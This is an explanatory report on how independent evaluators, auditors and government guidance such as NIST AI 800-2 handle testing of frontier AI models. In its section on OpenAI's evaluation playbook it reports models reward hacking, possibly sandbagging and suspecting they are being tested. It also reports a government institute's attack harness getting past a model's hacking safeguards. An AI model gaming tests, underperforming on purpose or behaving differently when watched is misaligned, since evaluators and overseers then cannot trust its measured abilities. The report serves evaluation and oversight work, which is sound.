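# Third-Party AI Evaluation: How Independent Evaluators, Auditors and Government Guidance Work Together

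## What is third-party AI evaluation, and who takes part in it?

Third-party AI evaluation is the testing of AI systems, and the checking of what companies claim about them, by people who are neither building nor buying the system. Most attention goes to frontier developers, companies whose AI models are among the most capable, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies test their own models (in-house evaluation) and publish some of the results in system cards, documents that describe a model's abilities and risks. Third-party evaluators repeat some of those tests, run their own, and occasionally examine the company as well as the model. They include non-profit groups, audit firms, academics and government institutes, and no single body oversees them. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025), on whether this work should become a profession, describes the field as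 fragmented and largely ad hoc.

A developer's staff know the model best, but they work for a company that wants to sell it. Outsiders have less reason to judge the model favorably but usually see much less of it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that neither position is enough and that independent people should get deep access to confidential information.

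These arrangements are recent. In July 2023 seven American companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including a commitment to have outsiders test their systems before release. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed the first US government testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic. Proposals for audits then multiplied. *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (Brown, 2026) describes a Virginia law of April 2026 that ordered a study of independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses or recognises to check AI developers or systems. According to the California State Assembly, a California bill, SB 813, would set up a commission to write standards for AI auditors and designate some of them as IVOs. By September 2026 the proposals included state and federal bills,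 executive actions and industry plans, which CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys.

### Six terms

People use the words of this field loosely, so it helps to fix them.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | A structured test of what an AI system can do, tends to do, or cannot do because of its safeguards | A tester gives a model 50 hacking exercises and counts how many it solves |
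| Verification | Checking whether a specific claim made by a company is true | A company states that it finished testing before release; a reviewer compares the dates in the logs |
| Audit | A systematic examination of a system or organisation against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion | A firm compares a developer's conduct with the developer's safety framework (its published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do at given thresholds) and reports where they differ |
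| Assurance | The justified confidence that an evaluation or audit gives to people who rely on it | A hospital's directors read the audit report and now have better grounds than the sales brochure |
| Certification | A statement by an outside body that a product, process, organisation or person meets a standard | A certifier confirms that a company manages its AI work as the standard ISO/IEC 42001 requires |
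| Accreditation | Formal recognition that a testing, auditing or certifying body is competent and impartial | A national accreditor examines that certifier's staff and methods, and approves it |

When a company claims very little, a reviewer can verify the claim without evaluating the system. "We thought about safety before deploying this system" may be true, as Brundage and colleagues point out, but a reviewer who confirms it learns nothing about the system. An audit measures against requirements, which the auditor settles before starting, according to ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this kind of checking. Testing a model just to see what turns up is valuable, but it isn't an audit.

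Writers still use these terms differently. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for measuring organisations as well as models. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by Fathom, a group that campaigns for IVOs, uses "audit" more narrowly, to suggest a check of a company's paperwork rather than a safety test of the model itself. Audits also differ in how thoroughly the auditor investigates, and Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe this. At level 1 the auditor relies heavily on information from the company, and at level 4 the auditor can rule out serious deception. They place the best practice of late 2025 at level 1.

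### First, second and third parties

ISO/IEC classify evaluators by their relation to what they evaluate. A first party provides it, as when a developer's own team tests its chatbot. A second party has an interest in using it, like a bank that tries out the chatbot before buying it. A third party is independent of the provider and has no interest in using it, like a non-profit that tests the chatbot but does not plan to use it.

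Government institutes are hard to classify as second or third parties. ISO/IEC list regulators who protect consumers as an example of second parties, because those regulators represent users. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) are not regulators, but their governments buy AI, which could also make the institutes second parties. Most writing on AI treats the institutes as third parties, and so does the rest of this report.

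Under the ISO/IEC definition, an outside consultant who acts on a company's behalf and under its control is doing first-party work. This includes some of what companies describe as external testing. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' own industry body, lists "supplementation" as one use of outside assessors. In this role, they provide specialist knowledge or extra help during a busy period, and focus less on judging the company's claims.

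A consultant who helped design a company's safeguards might return a year later to review them. Even if no one controls her, she faces what accountants call a self-review threat. The accountants' international code of ethics (IESBA, 2025) gives almost the same example, in which an accountant sets up a client's financial systems and then reports on how well they work. If the consultant overlooked requests split across several messages when designing the safeguards, she will probably overlook them again when testing, however honest she is. If she does think of them, she has to tell a paying client that her earlier work had a gap. ICAEW's *Three-party relationship*, guidance from the English chartered accountants' institute, advises reviewers who expect to give assurance later to stay out of designing or implementing the controls.

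Legal definitions may need to consider more than ownership to exclude the consultant. New York State Assembly's *Assembly Bill 11636* (2026) begins its definition of a third-party verifier by excluding affiliates of the developer. That test alone would not exclude her, because she owns no stake in the developer and belongs to no affiliate.

### The cast, and what each wants

The developer wants to release on schedule, catch dangerous faults before customers do, win contracts and keep its secrets. Its internal test team wants to find faults, but can come under pressure to narrow its tests or sign off early. Some developers also have a separate internal audit team, which checks whether the company follows its own rules and wants enough standing for managers to listen.

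Non-profit evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research want access and the freedom to publish. They often depend on developers' goodwill for access, but some depend on it less than others. In the discussion under *Notes on axes of variation in third-party risk assessment*, a member of the non-profit Redwood Research writes that losing official relationships with developers would not threaten Redwood's existence. A few outsiders become embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access close to that of senior staff. Commercial auditors want fees and repeat business, but they also want a reputation that makes their signature worth paying for, and these aims can conflict.

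Government institutes want to know what risks the newest models could pose to national security and public safety, and to develop better ways of testing. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent organisation, also publishes guidance, which is official advice on methods that is binding only if a law or contract adopts it. Standards bodies such as ISO want criteria that many countries and companies will use. Accreditors want the auditors they approve to deserve that approval, because their own credibility depends on it. Fathom proposes that the builder, tester and standard-setter be three separate organisations.

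Insurers, buyers and the public also use the results. Insurers want data to set prices, and Brundage and colleagues report that some exclude AI-related harm from their policies altogether. Buyers want to know whether a product is safe for their purpose without testing it themselves, and they want evidence of reasonable care in case someone later sues them. The public wants protection from harm but has no contract with anyone. American polling cited by Brundage and colleagues suggests that people prefer evaluation by independent experts to self-assessment by companies, and even to direct testing by government.

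### Who pays and who relies

Accountants have terms for these roles in IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2018), the international standard for assurance work on anything other than past financial statements. The *responsible party* answers for the thing being examined. The *engaging party* commissions the work, the *practitioner* carries it out and signs the conclusion, and the *intended users* rely on the report. Sometimes a separate *measurer or evaluator* produces the numbers that the practitioner judges. In AI, the measurer or evaluator could be a specialist testing firm or the developer itself.

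A developer that hires its own auditor is both the responsible party and the engaging party. It agrees the scope with the auditor and pays for the work, while the people who rely on the report, such as a hospital and its insurer, have no say in either. If the hospital hires the auditor instead, it both pays for the audit and uses the report, but the auditor may struggle to get access to the developer's records. Brown mentions a third arrangement, in which a regulator commissions the work and uses the report.

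The accountants' rules reduce the problem but don't remove it. The IAASB tells practitioners to refuse an assurance engagement if the client's limits on scope seem likely to prevent them from reaching any conclusion. It also considers an engagement more likely to have a rational purpose if the intended users helped choose the criteria. The ICAEW warns that once a developer posts a report on its website, it can reach readers who had no part in the engagement and don't fully understand the report's purpose.

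Whether the assurance profession's structure suits AI is debatable. Brown thinks it does, though he has a commercial interest in that view because his firm, BABL AI, sells AI audits. He also names three gaps. The central one is a shortage of suitable criteria for how AI systems behave. Auditors also need guidance on systems whose output varies, since a model may answer the same question differently on every run. Finally, the people best able to test a model often lack deep training in assurance, and trained assurers often lack the technical skill to test one.

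### One claim, from test to buyer

Suppose a developer announces: "our safeguards refuse 99% of prohibited requests." The claim and all the figures that follow are invented.

In an internal test, the developer's team sends the model 2,000 requests that company policy forbids and counts 1,980 refusals. If the requests were a random sample of everything prohibited, the true refusal rate would probably lie between about 98.5% and 99.4%, but nobody has a full list from which to draw such a sample. The team may have written blunt requests, which are easy to refuse, or reused the ones on which it tuned the safeguards. It may also have counted partial answers as refusals.

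A 99% block rate, even when reported honestly, is weaker protection than it sounds. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Real attempts are not independent, since some requests get through nearly every time and others never do, so readers can't tell from the percentage alone how well the safeguards would hold up against a persistent attacker.

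In the outside test, a non-profit writes 500 requests of its own, many disguised as fiction, translated into other languages or spread over several messages. The model refuses 455 of them, or 91%. The developer's figure of 99% can also be correct, because it describes different requests. The dangers at this step mostly concern access. The developer might supply a version that differs from the one it later releases, or allow a week for work that needs a month. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators get only black-box access, which means they can send requests and read the answers but can't see inside the model. If the contract lets the developer decide what the evaluator publishes, the public may hear only the 99% figure.

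The auditor's first problem in writing an audit report is the wording. The IAASB requires criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and "prohibited requests" doesn't meet those requirements until someone specifies which policy applies, in which languages, over how many attempts, and what counts as refusing. An auditor could avoid these questions by confirming only that the company's test produced 1,980 refusals out of 2,000. That conclusion would be accurate but of little use to anyone deciding whether to trust the safeguards.

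The form of an auditor's conclusion can also mislead. In a *reasonable assurance* engagement, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion. In a *limited assurance* engagement, the auditor does less work and reports only whether they found anything to suggest that the claim is materially wrong. A hurried reader can easily take a report that the auditor found no problem to mean that none exists.

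The **accreditor** checks whether an auditor is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of work, but doesn't examine the AI model itself. Problems arise when the auditor sells a different kind of work. Approval to certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001 shows that an auditor can judge how an organisation manages AI, but not that it can test safeguards. Brown notes that a company with excellent governance documents can still deploy a hiring model that produces biased results. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues still wanted someone to create an accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors.

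In this example, the buyer is a bank that sees "99%, independently audited" on a sales page and connects the model to its customers' accounts. The bank would prohibit requests to move money without authority, but the developer's list of prohibited requests doesn't include them. The bank's engineers also add untested instructions and tools, and three weeks later the developer updates the model. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want every report to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions fail. The auditor in this example stated those conditions on page 40 of the full report, but the sales page linked to the summary.

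## Which tests should companies run themselves, and which should outsiders run?

Developers run most tests of their own models and probably always will, because they can start while a model is still in training. It is harder to decide which of those tests outsiders should repeat, and which tests outsiders should write themselves.

### What in-house teams do well and badly

A developer's staff can test an unfinished model, change it and test it again the next day. They know how they trained it and which tools it works best with, and they can test it without sending secrets outside the company. Outsiders usually get access late and only for a short time. When METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, it had access for 10 business days. It ran a few tests of its own, but relied mainly on its earlier research and on material from Anthropic, including scores from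 in-house tests on 212 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee.

In-house staff are worse placed to judge the results, since their employer wants to sell the product. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research significantly but had not doubled its pace. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was a factor of just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also called a speed-up of more than two plausible. METR read the private version and calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. The public sentence was defensible, but "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026),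 METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It also thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Pressure to release makes this worse, though companies can resist it. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The chief executive announced that pause, so it is weak evidence that a test team could delay a launch on its own.

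### Confirmation, robustness and supplementation

The best-known account of what outside assessment is for comes from the Frontier Model Forum, which describes three functions: confirmation, robustness and supplementation. Member companies fund the Forum and their representatives sit on its board, according to its *Our mission*. In 2025 the members were the AI developers Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so the account shows how developers would like outside assessment to work.

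**Confirmation** means checking the developer's own work. An assessor can rerun the developer's tests, examine whether they measure the right thing, or check whether the conclusion follows from the results. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) took the last approach in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight".

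Evaluators doing confirmation may disagree with the company. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's report did not adequately support this claim. Each form of confirmation also has a limitation. The Forum notes that someone who reviews only a test's design will miss errors in how the developer ran it, and that documents describe how safeguards should work, which may not be how they work in practice.

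In **robustness** assessments, outsiders use their own methods to check whether the developer's conclusion holds. For example, before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) gave the model a constrained version of a public competition in AI research. METR judged the model a substantial step above Anthropic's earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, largely because it did well in that competition. Robustness assessments also include adversarial testing, in which outsiders attack a model's safeguards as a malicious user would. The Forum warns that the results depend heavily on the testers' skill, and that the worst attacks might be discovered only after release.

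**Supplementation** means lending the developer outside expertise or staff, and it can still count as first-party work. A biosecurity specialist, for example, might help an in-house team write questions about dangerous uses of biology that AI researchers would overlook. The Forum also makes the distinction between first-party and third-party work less clear by allowing "sufficiently independent" employees to carry out some robustness assessments.

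The Forum suggests that confirmation may be enough for models far from a dangerous threshold, while models near or past one might also need robustness assessments. This is a sensible way to allocate scarce evaluators, but the developer usually measures how close a model is to the threshold. A developer that underestimates the model's capabilities will also order too little outside testing.

### Who should write the test?

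The Forum leaves it to developers to decide when to call in outsiders. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a memo published by the Oxford Martin School, start from the public interest instead. They compare four ways to develop a test:

- Government institutes can build it themselves. This protects secrets and keeps companies at a distance, but it is expensive and does little to help other evaluators grow.
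- Government institutes can build it with contractors, which adds specialist knowledge but takes coordination.
- Governments, foundations or companies can fund third parties to build it independently. This encourages experiments, but makes quality harder to control.
- AI companies can build it. They have the expertise and can do it cheaply, but they have a conflict of interest.

To choose between these, Thurnherr and colleagues announce nine criteria, although they number only eight. Four concern the risk:

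1. how specialised the subject knowledge is
2. whether the work needs classified information
3. how urgent the test is
4. how strong an incentive the test's developer has to prevent the harm

The other four concern the method:

1. how much access to the model it requires
2. what it costs
3. what technical skill it takes
4. how easily someone else could verify that the test works

Their worked examples also consider how uncertain the risk is, which may be the missing ninth.

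Decision-makers apply the criteria in two steps. They first ask who is *capable* of developing the test, which rules out anyone without the necessary knowledge, clearance or access. They then ask which of the remaining candidates is most *suitable*, based on who would be quickest, who is independent enough given the stakes, and whether a public body would notice if a developer with a conflict of interest produced a test that didn't work.

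The table applies the procedure to two cases. Thurnherr and colleagues work through the bioweapons test. The tax test is an added example about ordinary reliability, which they don't discuss.

| | Can the model give detailed instructions for advanced bioweapons? | Does the model answer the same tax question correctly however a user phrases it? |
|---|---|---|
| Classified information | Possibly needed | Not needed |
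| Access to the model | Extensive | Ordinary user access |
| Who is capable | Government institutes and related public bodies | Companies, universities, non-profits and institutes |
| Harm if the test is poor | Potentially catastrophic, and falls on the public | Mostly costly mistakes for users |
| Can others check the test? | Few people could see it | Yes, by repeating it |
| Who should develop it | Government institutes, in-house | The company, if it publishes enough for others to repeat the test |

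Governments don't need to run every test that concerns a dangerous subject. Much testing for biological risk, such as measuring how well a model helps a novice troubleshoot laboratory work, needs no security clearance. For tests of whether a model helps with bioweapons using unclassified information, Thurnherr and colleagues recommend that public bodies fund several third parties. They would also consider requiring companies to develop tests that others can verify.

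The criteria can conflict, and they have no weights to show which matters more. If a new danger is urgent and the company could build a test in a week, speed is a reason for the company to run the test, even though almost anyone else would be more independent. Thurnherr and colleagues acknowledge that their framework isn't detailed enough to settle every case.

### Writing a test and running it

The organisation that writes a test doesn't have to run it. A non-profit could write 300 hacking exercises, give them to an AI developer to run every week during training, and then run a fresh set itself on the version due for release. The developer gets quick feedback, and the fresh set shows whether the model has merely learned the old exercises.

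This works best when the test suits any model. Some tests depend on *elicitation*, drawing out what a particular model can do, which may take many rounds of trial and error. Developing such a test requires almost as much access as running it. Interpreting the results is a separate job, and the interpreter may need to know in detail how the test was built. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic supplied the benchmark scores and METR interpreted them.

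*Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) looked at nine evaluation regimes in other industries. According to Thurnherr and colleagues' summary, governments or their appointees tend to take a larger part in running and judging evaluations where the risks are high and the information is sensitive. But too much government involvement can make a regime less efficient. For AI, this suggests reserving public bodies for the most dangerous subjects and leaving fast-changing methods to private evaluators, several of whom can repeat the same work.

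### Internal audit

An internal test team measures what a model does, while an internal audit team checks whether the company's controls work, including the test team's work. Internal auditors report to the board, so they can criticise the managers who decide on releases. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) found little evidence that outside checks extended to how frontier developers govern themselves. They set out four choices for a company that wants internal audit to fill that gap.

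Auditors can examine the model (do the tests for dangerous abilities reflect its real behavior?), the systems around it (would anyone notice a theft?) or the company's governance (who can override a decision not to release?). Findings about models go out of date fastest, while those about governance last longer but can give false reassurance. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had documented its risks and incident procedures but left known weaknesses unpatched.

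A company can staff its internal audit with employees, hire a firm to do the whole job, or combine the two. Gomez and colleagues favor an in-house chief audit executive who brings in specialists when needed. Employees know the systems and can safely see confidential information, while outsiders add skill and credibility. An outside firm that does the whole job is still doing internal audit on the company's behalf, so its work isn't a third-party audit.

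Companies in most industries audit their high-risk areas about once a year. Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major AI model releases at roughly 110 days, so about three models could appear between annual audits. They consider annual audits suitable for governance and stable systems, but recommend focused reviews of six to eight weeks for sudden problems and suggest automated, continuous checks for some technical controls.

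Organisation charts and written procedures describe what a company intends to do, so auditors can use them to judge whether a control is well designed, but not whether it works. Auditors need interviews and incident records to learn what happens in practice, and technical material such as logs and test results to check the model or its security.

Internal audit could also reduce how much outside auditors need to see. Gomez and colleagues suggest that internal auditors could keep the most sensitive material, while outside specialists rely on answers that the internal team has validated. They point to METR's review of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* from 2025, in which METR relied mainly on Anthropic's responses to a detailed list of assumptions and did not inspect most of the sensitive evidence. But any mistake in the company's answers would carry over into the outside report. The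 outside auditor would therefore need to recheck a sample, confirm that the internal auditors can go to the board, and tell readers which conclusions depend on the company's word.

### What OpenAI recommends

Even a fully independent evaluator can get the wrong answer by running a model badly. In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026), OpenAI asks that a score come with a precise claim that the test is meant to support and evidence that the result is valid.

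Much of the advice concerns the *harness*, the software around a model that gives it tools, keeps track of its progress and lets it retry. The right harness depends on the claim:

- To find out what a model can do, evaluators should use the strongest setup that a capable user would reasonably use.
- To compare models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same, and use a shared harness or a fixed set of them.
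- To test safeguards, they should mount the strongest credible attack within a stated budget.

These choices can greatly change the result. When Britain's AISI raised the budget in a hacking exercise from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that models process), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising, so a score from such a test is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

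OpenAI also lists five hazards that evaluators should check for:

- **Reward hacking:** the model gets credit through a shortcut. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After reviewers discounted successes that came from shortcuts, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.
- **Refusals:** the model declines a task that it could have done, so it looks less capable than it is.
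- **Contamination:** the model has seen the answers in training, or finds them online during the test.
- **Broken problems:** the task has a missing file, an unfair scoring rule or some other fault.
- **Sandbagging:** the model deliberately does badly. Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 reasons to hide its abilities, and it still answered correctly. But in 52% of those samples its recorded reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, against none in the comparison samples, so the good behavior is harder to interpret.

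The playbook doesn't settle how outsiders should test for misalignment, meaning a model's tendency to act against its developers' intentions. OpenAI says this needs more work.

### Should companies define good scrutiny?

One objection is that the companies being evaluated are defining what counts as good evaluation. OpenAI hopes its recommendations will inform national and international standards, and it asks evaluators who measure its models' capabilities to run at least one baseline through Codex, its own coding tool. The Forum advises giving assessors only the minimum information necessary. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out what evaluators of frontier models need, including expertise and independence. All of this advice could be sound and still omit whatever is awkward for developers. For example, OpenAI's playbook explains how to run a test well, but not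 who should choose its subject or decide whether to publish the result.

The companies can reply that they know how their systems must be run. GPT-5.5, for example, does better on long hacking exercises when the harness preserves important context throughout. An outsider who didn't know this would underestimate the model's abilities and make it look safer than it is. Sharing such advice works against the company's short-term interest, because better elicitation tends to reveal more dangerous abilities. OpenAI also draws many of its examples from outside evaluators, who can object if it misrepresents their work.

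This reply is more convincing about how to operate a model than about what counts as a pass. OpenAI reasonably warns that testers can exaggerate the danger by giving an attacker too large a budget. But the developer shouldn't set that budget, because its size can decide whether a safeguard passes. Evaluators can accept a company's technical help and still choose their own methods. When AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking requests, its experts used Codex to build a custom attack harness and found a single method that got past the safeguards on all the malicious requests in the test. However, OpenAI had supplied those requests, so the test couldn't show how the safeguards would handle requests OpenAI hadn't thought of.

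## What does government guidance tell evaluators to do?

Governments publish their own advice on how to evaluate AI, so evaluators don't have to get all their methods from the companies they test. In the United States, much of the recent advice follows from America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025. One section calls for an "AI evaluations ecosystem". It calls for NIST, including CAISI, to publish guidelines and resources that help federal agencies evaluate AI systems for their own missions and for compliance with existing law. It also calls for CAISI to bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year, and suggests that regulators explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI.

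The plan asked for guidelines for agencies, but NIST has since written guidance for developers and outside evaluators too. Common methods would help all three groups, because buyers could then compare a developer's results with an outside evaluator's.

In March 2026 CAISI announced a partnership with the General Services Administration (GSA), which does much of the federal government's buying and runs USAi, a secure AI platform for federal staff. CAISI agreed to supply testing tools and advice on methods, help GSA choose and interpret benchmarks, and help it test models in real federal work. The two agencies also promised guidelines and checklists for other agencies. Their announcement sets no pass mark and doesn't require vendors to hire outside evaluators. It lists faster AI adoption as one of its goals, and an agency that wants to adopt a model quickly has a reason to interpret mediocre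 test results favorably.

### Guidance on benchmarks

CAISI's main guidance so far concerns automated benchmarks, in which software, often another AI model, marks the answers. In January 2026 it released a draft called NIST AI 800-2. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the notice that accompanied the draft, its main readers are technical staff at developers, at organisations that use AI and at third-party evaluators. It has three parts:

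1. defining the objectives of the evaluation and selecting benchmarks
2. implementing and running the evaluation
3. analysing and reporting the results

NIST's draft guidance is voluntary. NIST took comments on it until March 31, 2026, and appears not to have published a final version since. It treated the subject as unsettled, asking commenters which of the practices were already established, which were still emerging, and when other kinds of evaluation would be more useful than benchmarks.

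In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published a finished guide, *Best Practice*, which builds on AI 800-2 and adds advice for third-party evaluators. The network consists of government institutes from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The guide is also voluntary, and it covers only evaluators who run existing automated tests, mostly tests of what a model can do.

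Evaluators begin by writing down why they are testing, and then define exactly what they want to measure and what they have left out. For example, they might replace "good at science", which is too loose, with "answers graduate-level chemistry questions correctly without web access", which a test can measure. The precise definition also limits what anyone can claim from the score. Evaluators should then explain why they think the test has construct validity, meaning that it measures the ability they defined.

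Next they choose a benchmark. The network advises them to read some of the questions and check that there are enough of them and that they are neither too easy nor too hard. If every leading model scores 97%, the benchmark can no longer rank them. They should also consider contamination, which is less likely if the questions or answers are private. NIST has tried this with AITE, a voluntary programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that NIST warned against reading too much into the early results, because the first version has few datasets and tasks.

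The evaluators then decide how to put the questions to each model, which should depend on what they want to learn, as in OpenAI's playbook. The network recommends scoring every model the same way, but suggests adjusting the prompt for each one when evaluators want to find the most a model can achieve.

An evaluator who tunes a prompt by trying 40 versions on the same questions and reports the best score will probably overstate the model's ability, because the best-scoring prompt partly fits the quirks of those questions. The network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in the field. It recommends dividing the questions into a handful for exploring by hand, a larger set for tuning, and a final set that the evaluator doesn't look at until the tuning is over.

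Evaluators should also record the settings they used, many of which can change the score:

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Sampling settings, such as temperature | They affect how much an answer varies from run to run. Some variation remains even at a temperature of zero. |
| Reasoning effort | More effort generally raises scores and costs, by different amounts in different subjects. |
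| The company hosting the model | Two hosts can serve the same underlying model with materially different abilities. |
| Safeguards | A model may refuse a task with its safeguards on and complete it with them off. |
| The rule for combining attempts | A model may get credit for its average performance or for a single success. |

The last of these can matter more than the choice of model. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, so its average score is 30%. If the evaluator gives credit for at least one success in five attempts, the score rises to about 83% (1 − 0.7⁵). If the evaluator requires at least three successes in five, it falls to about 16%. An evaluator worried about hackers, who can keep trying, might reasonably choose the 83%, while a hospital that will act on the model's first answer should use the 30%.

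When an AI model marks answers, the network asks evaluators to check a representative sample of its marks against human judgement. It also asks them to keep complete logs of model inputs and outputs, label each version of the test code, and start with small runs to catch mistakes before the full run. Evaluators should also read some transcripts, especially of failures and odd results, because they can't tell from an average score whether a model misread the instructions or found the answers online. If the model remarks that it seems to be in a test, they should report that alongside the score.

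Hosts sometimes serve a model in a degraded state, so the network suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating any large gap. This is a sensible way to catch a faulty setup, but an evaluator who investigates only the gaps that make the model look worse, and stops once the numbers match, will tend to reproduce the developer's result. Preregistration, in which evaluators write down and approve their experiments before they start on the model, would help to prevent this. The guide describes preregistration as best practice in its glossary but doesn't include it in its steps.

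### An evaluation planned under AI 800-2

Suppose a federal agency wants an AI assistant to answer its caseworkers' questions about who qualifies for disability benefits. It hires a non-profit to compare two models, A and B. This invented example follows the three parts of AI 800-2 and uses the network's more specific advice on how to carry them out.

**Objective and benchmark.** The non-profit defines what it will measure as "answering a caseworker's question about eligibility correctly, given the relevant regulations". It states that the test doesn't cover calculating payments or talking to claimants. It finds an existing benchmark of 1,000 questions whose answers the publisher keeps private, and reads 50 of the questions to check that they resemble the ones caseworkers ask.

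**Running the test.** The non-profit uses 5 questions to explore, 745 to tune the prompts and 250 for the final test. It gives each model the prompt that works best for it, but a third model marks both models' answers in the same way. Two benefits specialists also mark 100 of the tuning answers and disagree with the marking model on 6. The non-profit finds that this model has been accepting answers that omit a deadline, so it corrects the marking instructions and checks a fresh sample before starting the final test.

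**Analysis and report.** Model A answers 215 of the 250 final questions correctly (86%) and model B answers 205 (82%). Only A is right on 25 questions, and only B is right on 15. The 95% confidence interval for A's lead runs from about −0.9 to 8.9 percentage points, so B could be as good as A or slightly better. The non-profit reports this range with the two scores, along with the model versions, hosts, settings and prompts, including the prompts it tried and dropped.

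The 1,000 questions weren't enough to settle the matter because the non-profit used three-quarters of them for tuning. The network suggests using 70–80% for tuning as a starting point, but a footnote adds that the absolute number usually matters more than the percentage, so evaluators with many questions can use a smaller share. If the non-profit had kept 800 questions for the final test, the same pattern of answers would have put A's lead between about 1.2 and 6.8 points, and the agency would have had a clear answer.

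Better statistical methods can also help. In a companion document, AI 800-3, NIST applied generalised linear mixed models to the results of 22 frontier AI models on three benchmarks. These statistical models can estimate each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time. NIST found that in many cases they measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

Even if A clearly won, the agency wouldn't know whether the assistant would improve its decisions. Caseworkers may leave out an important fact when they ask a question, or trust an answer they should have checked. To find out, the agency has to test the assistant while caseworkers use it.

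### Guidance on whole systems

Two other NIST documents, which concern whole AI systems and the people who use them, cover testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). The older, *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), is an outline for an international standard. It treats evaluation as the broad activity and testing as one way of doing it. Verification, in the engineering sense that NIST uses here, means checking a product against its specification, and validation means checking that it meets the needs of its intended use.

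The benefits assistant could pass verification and fail validation. Suppose the contract requires it to answer within five seconds and cite a regulation every time. It does both, but caseworkers can't follow the citations and go back to asking a colleague. An evaluator who had only the contract and the software would miss this, because validation requires knowing how the organisation works. NIST points out that this knowledge is often split between developers, who understand the model but may not know how customers use it, and customers, who know their needs but can't see inside the model.

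The outline proposes a framework for choosing evaluation methods and leaves out detailed technical requirements because NIST thinks the field is changing too quickly for them. The framework would help organisations define their objectives, turn them into requirements and pick suitable methods. The outline also acknowledges that many results will be probabilities and will go out of date, and that some objectives are too vague to turn into criteria that can be tested rigorously enough for high assurance.

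The second document, NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST AI 200-2, August 2026), describes a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own goals. The finished assessment, a "TEVV-Athlon", puts the system through "Events" and "Tools" that produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. For the benefits assistant, an agency might combine a benchmark, an attempt by hostile testers to extract claimants' data, and a month-long trial in one office with a staff survey. NIST intends the framework to work for anything from simple statistical models to AI agents, and organisations can apply it as they need.

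Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, recommends NIST's framework to leaders who rely on checklists. But the framework is flexible enough that two agencies could both follow it, choose different events and end up with results that nobody can compare. A vendor could also choose the events its product is likely to do well in. Comments closed on October 6, 2026. NIST had asked, among other things, how to define testing, evaluation, verification and validation, a year after it proposed definitions of all four in the outline.

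### How guidance gains force

Contracts, standards and laws can each turn this voluntary advice into an obligation.

A contract is the quickest way to make the guidance binding, and the partnership between CAISI and GSA could lead to one. If GSA required a vendor to "evaluate the model in accordance with NIST AI 800-2", the vendor would have to provide an evaluation but could still pick an easy benchmark. A tighter clause would specify the benchmark, the model version, the evaluators and the minimum score. It would also give the date of the guidance, since a draft can change.

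Standards take longer. NIST plans to give its draft standard on testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in the ISO and IEC group on AI standards. If the committee proposes it and the international group takes it up, members will negotiate the text, and NIST will have no more influence than a typical contributor. ISO and IEC standards are voluntary too, but contracts and laws can refer to them more easily than to a draft from one country's agency.

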